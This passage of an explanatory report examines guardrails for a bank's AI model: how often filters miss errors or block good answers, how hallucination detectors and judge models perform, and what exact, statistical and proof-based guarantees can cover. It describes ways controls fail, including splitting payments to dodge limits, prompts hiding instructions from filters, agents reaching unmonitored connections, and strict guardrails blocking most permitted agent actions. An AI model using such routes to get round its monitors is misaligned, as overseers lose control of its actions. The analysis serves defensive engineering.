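Among the answers that reach customers, the classifier still cuts the share with a material error from 1% to about 0.17%. But it flags thousands of answers, which the company must either block or check. If an employee spent three minutes on each flag, the checking would take 488 hours a month, about three full-time jobs.

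### Adding a second filter

The bank might add a second filter to catch the remaining 150 wrong answers. If that filter also misses 15%, and its misses are unrelated to the first filter's, the pair misses 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, or about 22 answers a month. But the answers that got past the first filter may be harder to catch. If the second filter misses 60% of them, the pair misses 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%, or 90 answers a month.

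Yang measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 5.2% of actions, about half of each judge's misses. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 1.1%. The text patterns alone missed 13.4%, but combining them with one of these judges reduced the misses to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

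Buying the second judge from another company may not help much. In Yang's best-documented data, judges from different vendors overlapped about as much as judges from the same one. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) also warns that models from different providers make correlated errors. Two classifiers can also fail on the same language. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can parse Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script.

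A filter's miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other filters. When Yang extended the text patterns with rules for cloud systems, the patterns' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. For the mortgage answer, it might make sense to pair a judge model with a simple program that compares any fee in the answer with the customer's contract. Yang tested prepared examples, with no attacker adapting to the filters, and the results do not prove that rules and judges fail independently.

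The miss rate can also depend on how a firm counts referrals to staff. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if asking for human review counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it did not. The higher figure applies to a bank where nobody reads the referrals.

Adding a second filter also increases false blocks. If two filters have false-block rates f₁ and f₂ and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂). Two filters at 9% would block 17.2% of good answers, about 17,000 a month. If the bank instead blocked an answer only when both filters flagged it, false blocks would fall to about 800 a month, again assuming independence, but 28% of the wrong answers would get through.

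### When the block is the mistake

A false block means that someone who asked a legitimate question did not get an answer. A customer reporting a stolen card may use the same words as a fraudster. A patient who asks how many more painkillers are safe to take today may sound like someone planning self-harm, and a refusal could delay advice the patient needs within the hour.

The tone of a refusal can also do harm. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, give the example of an assistant that offers calming techniques in a clinic's waiting room. A reply that does not reflect a person's urgency or distress can seem dismissive and worsen their anxiety. They do not measure how often this happens. They argue that fixed categories and thresholds handle such cases badly because the same reply may support one person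 and hurt another.

Ray's experiments with agents give an idea of how much work a strict guardrail can prevent. The guardrail reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 simulated tasks. But in the 560 tasks set in an office workspace, it brought no gain in security, because no attack succeeded even without it. It still blocked 85% of the agent's proposed actions there, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

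False blocks also probably affect some users more than others. If chemistry questions trigger a chemical-weapons filter more often than other questions do, questions about drug doses, debt or domestic abuse will probably trigger filters for medical advice, fraud or violence more often too. The false-block rate could average 1% overall but be much higher for the people with the most pressing questions.

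Developers can reduce false blocks in training. Sharma and colleagues included harmless questions about dangerous subjects in their training data, such as how civilians can protect themselves from chemical weapons. Firms can also change what happens after a flag. A hospital could connect the patient to a nurse, and a bank could show the relevant page of its fee schedule, so that people whose questions are wrongly blocked still get an answer, though later.

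### A test on the firm's own traffic

The bank can test a filter on its own conversations by running it in shadow mode, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month. The filter scores live traffic without blocking anything. Employees who know the mortgage products then judge a random sample of answers against the written policy, without seeing the filter's results. With about 2,000 permitted answers in the sample, the bank could estimate a false-block rate of 9% to within 1.3 percentage points.

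Misses are harder to measure because they are rare. At the assumed rates, only about one in 600 unflagged answers is wrong, so employees would have to read about 18,000 of them to find 30 misses. A faster method is to take real answers, change a fee, a date or a condition, and run the altered versions through the filter. With 400 planted errors, the bank could measure a detection rate of 85% to within about 3.5 percentage points. The supplier should not see these examples, or the filter may do well on them and badly on new ones, as happened in Young's comparison. The bank still needs the random sample to check that the planted errors resemble real ones.

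The bank should use half of the examples to choose the threshold and the other half to measure the error rates. It should report the rates separately for each language and type of question. If it plans to use several filters, it should count the errors that all of them miss.

A short live trial should follow, because a block can change what the agent or customer does next. When Ray ran 389 agent tasks with and without the strict guardrail, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it, after a block had led the agent to try something else. If the bank's filter blocks a customer's question, the customer may rephrase it, call the branch or give up.

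If the filter misses most of the planted fee errors at every threshold the bank can accept, the bank needs another control before its assistant answers questions about mortgage fees.

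## How well automated checks catch false statements

To catch a polite, plausible error like the false statement about the mortgage fee, the bank has to compare the answer with something else, such as the retrieved documents, a calculation, other answers to the same question, or a second model's verdict.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking a hard exam. Most tests of models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does, so developers who train for high scores get models that guess. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. The paper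 recommends changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding more hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

Some guessing starts when the model first learns to predict text. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) uses an old statistical result that the share of examples in a sample that occur exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. If many facts of some kind, such as the birthdays of little-known people, occur only once in the training text, many others of that kind probably never occur, and the model can only guess them.

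Training can reduce guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### Testing each claim

A groundedness check splits an answer into claims that can each be true or false. It finds the retrieved passage most relevant to each claim, and a model judges whether the passage supports the claim. If any claim fails, the system blocks or rewrites the answer. *FinGround* (2026) does this for questions about US company filings. It reduced hallucinations by 68% compared with systems that had the same documents, but it caught only 71.4% of errors when the wrong figure was within 5% of the right one.

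Ordinary code is better at checking figures. A program can extract the number from the answer, look up the inputs, apply the formula and compare the results to the cent. It will catch even small differences, but someone has to specify which inputs and formula to use.

A check that takes less computation measures how much of the answer's wording also appears in the source. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this on 15,443 pairs of true and false answers from PHANTOM, a benchmark that Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built from financial filings. In the median true answer, 54.5% of three-word sequences appeared in the source, compared with 33.8% in the median false one. But a quarter of the true answers scored 15% or less because they paraphrased the source, while three quarters of the false ones scored above 24%. A threshold high enough to stop most false answers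 would therefore also block many true ones.

### A grounded answer that is still wrong

Suppose the mortgage customer owed 180,000 at the start of the year and wants to repay 5,000 early. The search returns the bank's current rule for fixed-rate mortgages, under which customers may repay up to 10% of their start-of-year balance each year without a fee and pay 2% on anything above that. The assistant replies that the customer can repay 18,000 this year for free, so there is no fee on 5,000.

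The groundedness check finds the 10% allowance in the passage. The code confirms that 10% of 180,000 is 18,000 and that 5,000 is less than that, so the answer passes both checks.

However, this customer signed an older contract, which has no allowance and charges 2% on every early repayment. The true fee is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100. The passage was accurate and up to date, but it described other customers' mortgages. Asking the assistant ten times would probably produce the same answer each time, since every run would use the same passage. A second model given only this passage would probably agree too.

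An answer based on an outdated fee schedule would pass in the same way, and so would one that left out a relevant fact. Suppose the customer has the newer mortgage but has already repaid 16,000 this year. Only 2,000 of the allowance would be left, and the fee would be 2% of the remaining 3,000, or 60. The assistant would have stated the rule correctly but left out the earlier repayments.

The bank can catch all three errors if its code calculates the fee from the customer's contract and payment record. A law firm rarely has such a record to check against. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough, because a source's authority depends on jurisdiction, date and status, among other things. For example, a model can accurately quote a real judgment that a higher court has overturned. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu,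 Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that CourtListener, a large free collection of US court opinions, does not indicate whether a precedent is still good law.

### Asking the same question several times

If a model is guessing, its guesses may differ from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their software asks the model the same question about ten times and groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula:

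H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and Σ sums over the groups. Suppose six of ten answers say there is no mortgage fee, three say 2% and one says 3%. With natural logarithms, H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90. H would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. The bank could block answers when H is above some threshold, and conformal methods can help choose a threshold with a statistical error bound.

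Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, using a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a method that treated every change of wording as a disagreement. Semantic entropy can raise false alarms, for example when some answers give a full date and others only the year.

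Semantic entropy relies on a model's errors varying between attempts. As Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected trivia and science questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra attempts. For four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, no better than chance, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied.

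Long answers are another weak point. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that one false claim makes another more likely, because the model treats its own earlier text as settled. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on the later false claims than on the first one, although there were nearly four times as many of them. A bank that relies on semantic entropy should test it on answers as long as the ones its customers receive.

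### A second model as judge

Many firms use a second language model as a judge to check whether the documents support an answer. Chen and colleagues tested such a judge on financial filings. They had a model write nine kinds of false answers and checked that the answers were false. The judge missed about 22% of them overall. It missed 5.3% of false claims about regulation, 6.8% of wrong numbers and 38.2% of reasoning errors.

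Chen and colleagues report 80.2% accuracy for this judge. A program that flagged every answer would have scored higher, because about 89% of the test answers were false. The paper also describes an improved judge with 95.6% accuracy, but that judge is instructed to compare each answer with the correct one, which a bank's filter would not have.

A detector can also spot false answers in a test without checking what they say. In the original PHANTOM data, false answers averaged 76.5 words and true ones 35.0, so a detector could do fairly well by counting words. Counting words may not help with real customers, who can receive short wrong answers.

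A judge may also repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model consistently got wrong. In Yang's agent tests, however, judges from different vendors missed many of the same errors. These results are compatible because Tan's models answered from memory, where their training may have left different gaps, while Yang's judges assessed the same text. Yang's tests are probably closer to a bank's situation, since its judge reads the same text as its assistant.

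Bad evidence can also mislead a judge. In *FinReflectKG*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) built a benchmark of 755 annotated answers about company filings. According to Chen and colleagues, adding irrelevant or wrong database facts to the benchmark's evidence lowered most detectors' scores on one measure, by 84% in the worst case. The judges gave more weight to the tidy database entries than to the text of the filing.

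A judge with search tools catches more errors, but many of its flags can be false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and had AI agents look up the citations. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors without these tools and 84.4% with them, but only 40.8% of the passages it then flagged contained errors. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged did contain one. Half the excerpts had errors, so the share of false alarms would be higher in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer.

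Some false alarms came from the database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% of these, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) similarly points out that a model appears to hallucinate more when the reference database is less complete.

### What an answer leaves out

An omission is harder to check than a false statement because there is no sentence to test. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare 450 AI-written clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, and the notes wrongly left out 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's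 diagnosis or treatment. They found 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions, so an audit that counted only hallucinations would have missed more than three quarters of the major errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judge models can detect missing facts and false statements in clinical notes. The researchers took notes that they had checked against the transcripts and made 500 flawed copies, either removing a fact or adding or altering one. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Across eight designs, the judges did so in 79% to 94% of cases when the copy contained a false statement, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

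Telling the judge to look for missing information, or asking it eight times, made little difference. Detection improved when the software listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version of this method found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Fox and colleagues ran the eight basic designs without letting the model reason first, so those results may understate what current models can do, but even the improved methods missed most of the notes with omissions.

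The table shows how much the results depend on the kind of error. The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Error | Test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation with a word or two changed | Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with tools | 95.2% |
| False claim about regulation | Chen and colleagues, first judge | 94.7% |
| Wrong number | Chen and colleagues, first judge | 93.2% |
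| Misstated legal ruling | Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with tools | 83.2% |
| Reasoning error | Chen and colleagues, first judge | 61.8% |
| Wrong page number in a citation | Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with tools | 52.8% |
| Fact missing from a clinical note | Fox and colleagues, better version | 36.9% |

A useful list for the mortgage assistant would contain the facts that change the fee: the contract, the balance and any earlier repayments. Code could then block any answer that did not take all of them into account.

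### Error rates in medicine, law and finance

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products that write clinical notes. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that two AI models confirmed in a strict review. Two of the products described a physical examination after telephone consultations, when none could have taken place. Clinicians who checked samples of the errors without knowing the models' verdicts confirmed 32 of 33.

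On the same sample of notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict a standard the reviewers applied. Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI systems, which gives them an interest in finding errors, but they published every finding with its evidence. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A hospital cannot compare two suppliers' error rates unless the same reviewers applied the same standard to both.

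The prompt also affects how many errors the model makes. In Asgari and colleagues' tests, each on 25 consultations, a better prompt reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Having the model list the facts before it wrote the note raised those counts to 47 and 25, although listing facts had helped Fox's team check notes.

The best-known figures for law come from a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, which is now mainly of historical interest. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) recounts that commercial research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in that study, although their makers had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. In a newer comparison, Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fabricated or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% in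 early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They did not count real cases that failed to support the argument, so the full error rate was higher.

Finance has fewer measurements from live systems like Ryt Bank's, and public benchmark rankings may be a poor substitute for them. The software company JurisTech (2026) found that a model ranked second on a public hallucination benchmark came last on the company's own finance task.

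### What better models change

One could argue that better models will make these checks unnecessary, and models have improved. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested models with 204 questions about figures that did not appear in a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented the evidence, and GPT-5.5 avoided doing so 98.1% of the time. A better model might also notice that a passage about mortgage fees does not say which contracts it covers, and look up the customer's contract before answering.

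These results do not show that the bank can stop checking. A model could answer all 204 questions correctly and still have a true error rate of about 1.5%, which is above the rate assumed for the bank. Claude Opus 4.8, also a 2026 model, scored only 81.4%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports significantly fewer hallucinations with GPT-5 but still calls them a fundamental challenge.

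The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. When Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many consistent errors. If this holds for newer models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Larger models lose more of their initial accuracy advantage over a long answer but remain much more accurate than smaller ones, so the data don't support Chakrabarti's broader claim that bigger models are less reliable. On one set of long factual answers, the smallest model in a family started with 63.0% of its claims false and ended at roughly 72%, a relative increase of about 14%. The largest went from 11.1% to roughly 28%, a relative increase of about 153%.

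A lower error rate per statement does not always mean fewer errors overall. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones, which take longer to verify. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. More lawyers and litigants now use AI, so the count does not show that models are getting worse, but courts still have to deal with the filings.

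Checking also becomes less efficient as the assistant improves. Suppose a judge model catches 80% of the bank's wrong answers and flags 3% of the good ones. If the assistant's monthly errors fell from 1,000 to 100, the judge's flags would fall only from 3,770 to 3,077, and the share of flagged answers that were actually wrong would drop from 21% to 2.6%. Employees would review about four fifths as many flagged answers to find a tenth as many errors, even if they noticed every error in those answers. At some point the bank may reasonably decide to check only answers that could cost customers a lot.

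### What would settle it

Most of these detector tests used errors that researchers planted, and many used models that suppliers have since replaced. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that no existing benchmark has all the properties a good test needs. Benchmarks with long retrieved documents are especially scarce. A review cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* found that only two of 30 medical summarization studies tested their models on data from outside institutions.

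A better study would start with a random sample of real conversations. Reviewers with access to each customer's contract would mark every materially wrong statement and omission, and record whether it came from an outdated document, the wrong contract, missing information or fabrication by the model. The researchers would then run several current detectors on the same conversations and report how many errors of each kind each one caught at a fixed false-block rate, such as 1%. They would repeat the study whenever the supplier released a new model.

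If errors of every kind became rarer with each release, that would support the view that better models solve the problem. If detectors caught most errors of each kind, that would support layered guardrails. If most of the remaining errors came from outdated documents or the wrong contract, the bank would do better to spend money on its records than on another judge.

The study would be expensive. If the error rate were 1%, reviewers would have to read at least 10,000 conversations to find even 25 errors of each kind. At 0.1%, they would have to read all of the bank's conversations for a month.

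## What can be guaranteed exactly, statistically or not at all

A test result, such as "the filter caught 340 of 400 planted errors", describes only the examples tested. Even if a bank's reviewers read every conversation its assistant had in a month, they would learn only how often it went wrong that month. Test results are easily confused with two stronger kinds of claim. A proof, such as one showing that the software never sends more than 1,000 without approval, covers every case that meets its assumptions. A statistical bound, such as "at most 10% of answers to questions like these contain a false claim", limits how often errors occur under stated conditions.

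If a payment of 2,000 goes out without approval, either the proof contains a mistake or one of its assumptions was false, and engineers can find out which. The 10% bound, by contrast, may still hold after a customer receives a false answer, because the test result doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

### Policies that no filter can enforce perfectly

Amer and colleagues prove when a perfect guardrail can exist. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that takes a prompt and an output and always returns either "block" or "pass". An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, by blocking everything or passing everything.

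Their Theorem 1 shows that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine for any text, in finite time and without error, whether the policy forbids it.

If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given text, the guard can run it. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain text. They can go through every combination of prompt and random choices in order, running the model on each, until it produces that text. The search must end because the model can produce any text. They then give the guard the prompt and the text, and its output is the correct answer. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, there is no exact guard either.

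For an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. So a guard that never passes a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones. This also holds when the guard is itself a language model.

Some policies that sound simple are undecidable. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete customer records. Someone could write a program that runs a second program and deletes the records only if the second one finishes. To judge the first program, a guard would have to determine whether the second one finishes. A policy that forbids exactly the false statements of whole-number arithmetic is also undecidable, although it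 is decidable if the statements use only addition.

### How far the theorem reaches

The bank's assistant gives answers of limited length, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Only finitely many texts fit within that limit, and a complete list of the forbidden ones would be an exact guard. But a model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can write 10<sup>5000</sup> different answers of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could compile that list. Much shorter methods exist for some policies, although Amer and colleagues show that if a policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce a correct guard for every length.

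The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, because most of the texts a guard gets wrong may never come up. Suppose more than 99.9% of the assistant's answers come from a finite collection, and staff have marked each answer in it as permitted or forbidden. A guard that passes only the answers marked as permitted never lets a forbidden one through and blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a collection exists for any model and any percentage below 100, though it may be far too large for staff to mark.

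A low average error gives little protection against attackers, who look for the rare failures. Amer and colleagues show that if attackers account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ, however small the average error. If one in 10,000 of the bank's conversations were an attack, 5% of attacks succeeded, and each success cost 10,000, the bank would lose about 5,000 a month.

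An exact filter can also exist but take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Roughly, a prompt can hide an instruction that the model does enough computation to uncover but a much faster filter does not. The researchers concede that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way, but argue that the result should make people less confident in filters that have no access to a model's internals.

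Neither result explains why a filter would miss the false statement about the mortgage fee, since the fee takes only a few steps to work out from the customer's records.

### Rules about form and rules about meaning

A rule that forbids any output with 16 digits in a row is decidable. A program can read the output once and always determine correctly whether it breaks the rule. But this guarantees only that the rule is enforced as written, and the bank wants to keep account numbers private. The rule lets through an account number written out in words and blocks a 16-digit parcel tracking number.

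"No payment above 1,000 without approval" is also exact, since software can compare two numbers and look for a record of approval. An attacker could get around it by making ten payments of 999. A limit on the total sent to each recipient in a day prevents this, and Ray shows that it is exact too. The software keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a payment only if the new total stays within the limit. This works only if every payment goes through the software and nobody can tamper with its clock.

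A small change to a rule can make it unenforceable. For example, a program that can only allow or block each payment in advance cannot enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. It has to decide before the confirmation arrives, and it cannot reverse the payment if none does.

Ray also looks at whether software can check the rules themselves. If the language for writing rules is powerful enough, no algorithm can always tell whether a rule could ever block anything. But an algorithm can do this for simple spending limits, quotas and withdrawn permissions, so a bank that keeps its rules this simple can check before launch whether any of them will never have an effect.

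The rule "never give unsuitable advice" is much harder to enforce. Whether a customer should repay a mortgage early depends on their savings, their job and their plans, and two qualified advisers may disagree. Until someone specifies which advice is unsuitable for which customers, no one can prove that the assistant never gives it. The bank could adopt a narrower rule instead, such as allowing only sentences from an approved list. Software can enforce that exactly, but the assistant would be less useful, and an approved sentence could still be bad advice for a particular customer.

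### Why limits on actions can be exact

Amer and colleagues distinguish a guard, which inspects a text before anyone uses it, from a monitor, which watches a program while it runs and can stop it before each action. Suppose an AI agent writes a program that might transfer money. No guard can always determine from the program's text whether it will ever make a transfer. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it can let the program run and stop it just before a transfer. It prevents every forbidden transfer and never interferes with a program that makes none.

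The guarantee fails if the agent can also reach the payment system through an old, unmonitored connection. A program can also do harm through actions that nobody forbade because they look ordinary, such as saving a file with dangerous contents.

Monitoring actions does not solve the problem of false statements, even though sending an answer is an action too. To enforce a rule against sending false statements, the monitor would have to judge whether each answer contains one before it goes out, which is the same task the guard has.

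### Proofs about classifiers

A trained classifier is a fixed mathematical function, so researchers can try to prove how it behaves as well as test it. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three toxic-text classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to prove that each would flag a whole region of toxic content.

They studied only the classifier's final step. By that point, the classifier has turned the text into a list of numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers recorded these lists for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a close-fitting box around them, which amounts to a lowest and a highest value in each dimension. The lowest sum anywhere in the box is

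z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ is the weight in dimension i, lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values there, and b is a constant. If even this point scores above the threshold, the classifier's final step will flag everything in the box.

Every box failed for all three classifiers, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones, because each contained a point that scored below the threshold. Some of the toxic texts they had used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, so any box around those texts had to fail, and an ordinary test would have found the same misses.

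The researchers also modeled the toxic texts as bell-shaped clouds of points and calculated the share of each cloud that lay above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage.

| Classifier | Toxic test texts caught | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 80% |
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 55% |

The coverage depends on how well a bell shape fits the data, so it is closer to an estimate than to a proof about every toxic text. For Llama, the researchers had to use a simpler shape that ignores how the numbers vary together, which may partly explain why a classifier that caught every toxic test text has a coverage of only 80%. A lower threshold raised BERT's coverage to 100%, but the paper's test figures imply that it would then block 59 of 100 harmless texts, up from 6.

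Each counterexample is a list of numbers that Kezins and colleagues cannot turn back into text, so a developer cannot read the message that would get through or know whether any real message would produce those numbers. The calculation also leaves out all the earlier layers of the classifier. For now, the bank would learn more from planting errors in real answers.

### A bound on false claims

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a limit on future errors. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to factual claims. The system deletes the claims in which it has the least confidence, and conformal prediction determines how many it has to delete.

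Suppose the bank collects 500 of its assistant's answers. Software splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, for instance based on how often it recurs when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Staff mark each claim as true or false. For each answer, the bank then finds the lowest cutoff that would have removed every false claim. If an answer contains a true claim that scored 0.9, a false one that scored 0.6 and a true one that scored 0.4, the cutoff has to be just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.4.

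The bank now has 500 cutoffs, which it sorts from lowest to highest. For n answers and an error allowance of α, it uses the cutoff at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". With 500 answers and an allowance of 10%, 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the bank uses the 451st smallest. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores below it.

The proof assumes that a new question is exchangeable with the 500 old ones, which means that all 501 were equally likely to arrive in any order. The cutoff that the new answer needs is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. The system removes every false claim if that cutoff is among the lowest 451, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. The proof assumes nothing about how the language model works or how good the confidence scores are, but poor scores cause the system to delete more true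 claims.

The bound applies to the average over similar questions. Suppose 90% of customers have ordinary mortgages and 10% have unusual ones. If 5% of answers to the first group and 55% of answers to the second contain a false claim, the overall rate is 10%, and the bank has kept its promise.

The bound also depends on what staff counted as false. If they compared the claims only with the retrieved passages, they would have marked the false statement about the mortgage fee as true. Deleting claims can also make an answer more misleading. If the system keeps "you can repay 10% a year without a fee" but deletes "older contracts have no such allowance", the remaining claim is true of some mortgages but wrong for this customer.

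A 10% allowance would be useless to the example bank, because its assistant already makes a material error in only 1% of conversations. To promise 0.5%, the bank would need at least 199 marked answers. With exactly 199, the formula gives the strictest cutoff that any of those answers required.

### What the bound costs

The system can always meet its guarantee by deleting every claim, because an empty answer contains no false claims. In Mohri and Hashimoto's test on short biographies written by GPT-4, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the system kept around half of the claims.

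Stricter guarantees can require removing far more claims from the answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on questions that may require searching for documents several times. Without it, documents fully supported 56% to 76% of the answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. With a target of 95%, that share rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but the system kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and about 50% to 90% of the answers were empty.

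Part of this loss probably comes from the small samples, since Rehman and Yeh set each threshold from only 30 answers. At a target of 95%, the formula gives 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the system always used the strictest cutoff in the sample. With several hundred answers, a single difficult one would matter much less.

Ray had the same difficulty when testing guardrail judges. There were only 35 violations, and Ray used about half of them to set each threshold. With 17 or 18 examples, the smallest miss rate the method can guarantee is just over 5%, so when Ray allowed the judges to miss at most 5% of violations, the method set thresholds at which all 23 judges blocked everything. With an allowance of 10%, one judge missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the permitted items.

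### When the conditions change

The bound holds only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, show that a small change can break this assumption. They had eight small models answer multiple-choice questions. For each question, the method returned a set of options that was supposed to include the right answer 90% of the time. On one difficult benchmark, the set included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the models ran with the same settings as when the threshold was set.

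Changing only the model's temperature or numerical precision between setting the threshold and using it lowered the figure to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case, even though the questions and the trained models stayed the same. Other combinations of settings did little harm, so a firm cannot assume that a change is safe because an earlier one was.

A guarantee can also fail when the answers come from a different source than the sample used to set the thresholds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from a smaller model. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target in several tests, most clearly on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false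 claims to the sample brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

There are partial remedies. Doula and Mühlhäuser calculate a threshold for every setting a firm might use and apply the most cautious one. This covers settings the firm has thought of, but not a new model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give more weight to past examples close to the new question. This kept the error rate closer to the target when the subject changed, but it can't help much if nothing in the sample resembles the question.

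The bank would therefore have to collect and mark new answers whenever its supplier changed the model, the fee schedule changed, or customers began asking about something new. If it missed such a change, nothing in the assistant's answers would show that the guarantee no longer held. Attackers deliberately ask questions unlike those in the sample, which breaks the assumption behind the guarantee.

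### Checking answers with logic

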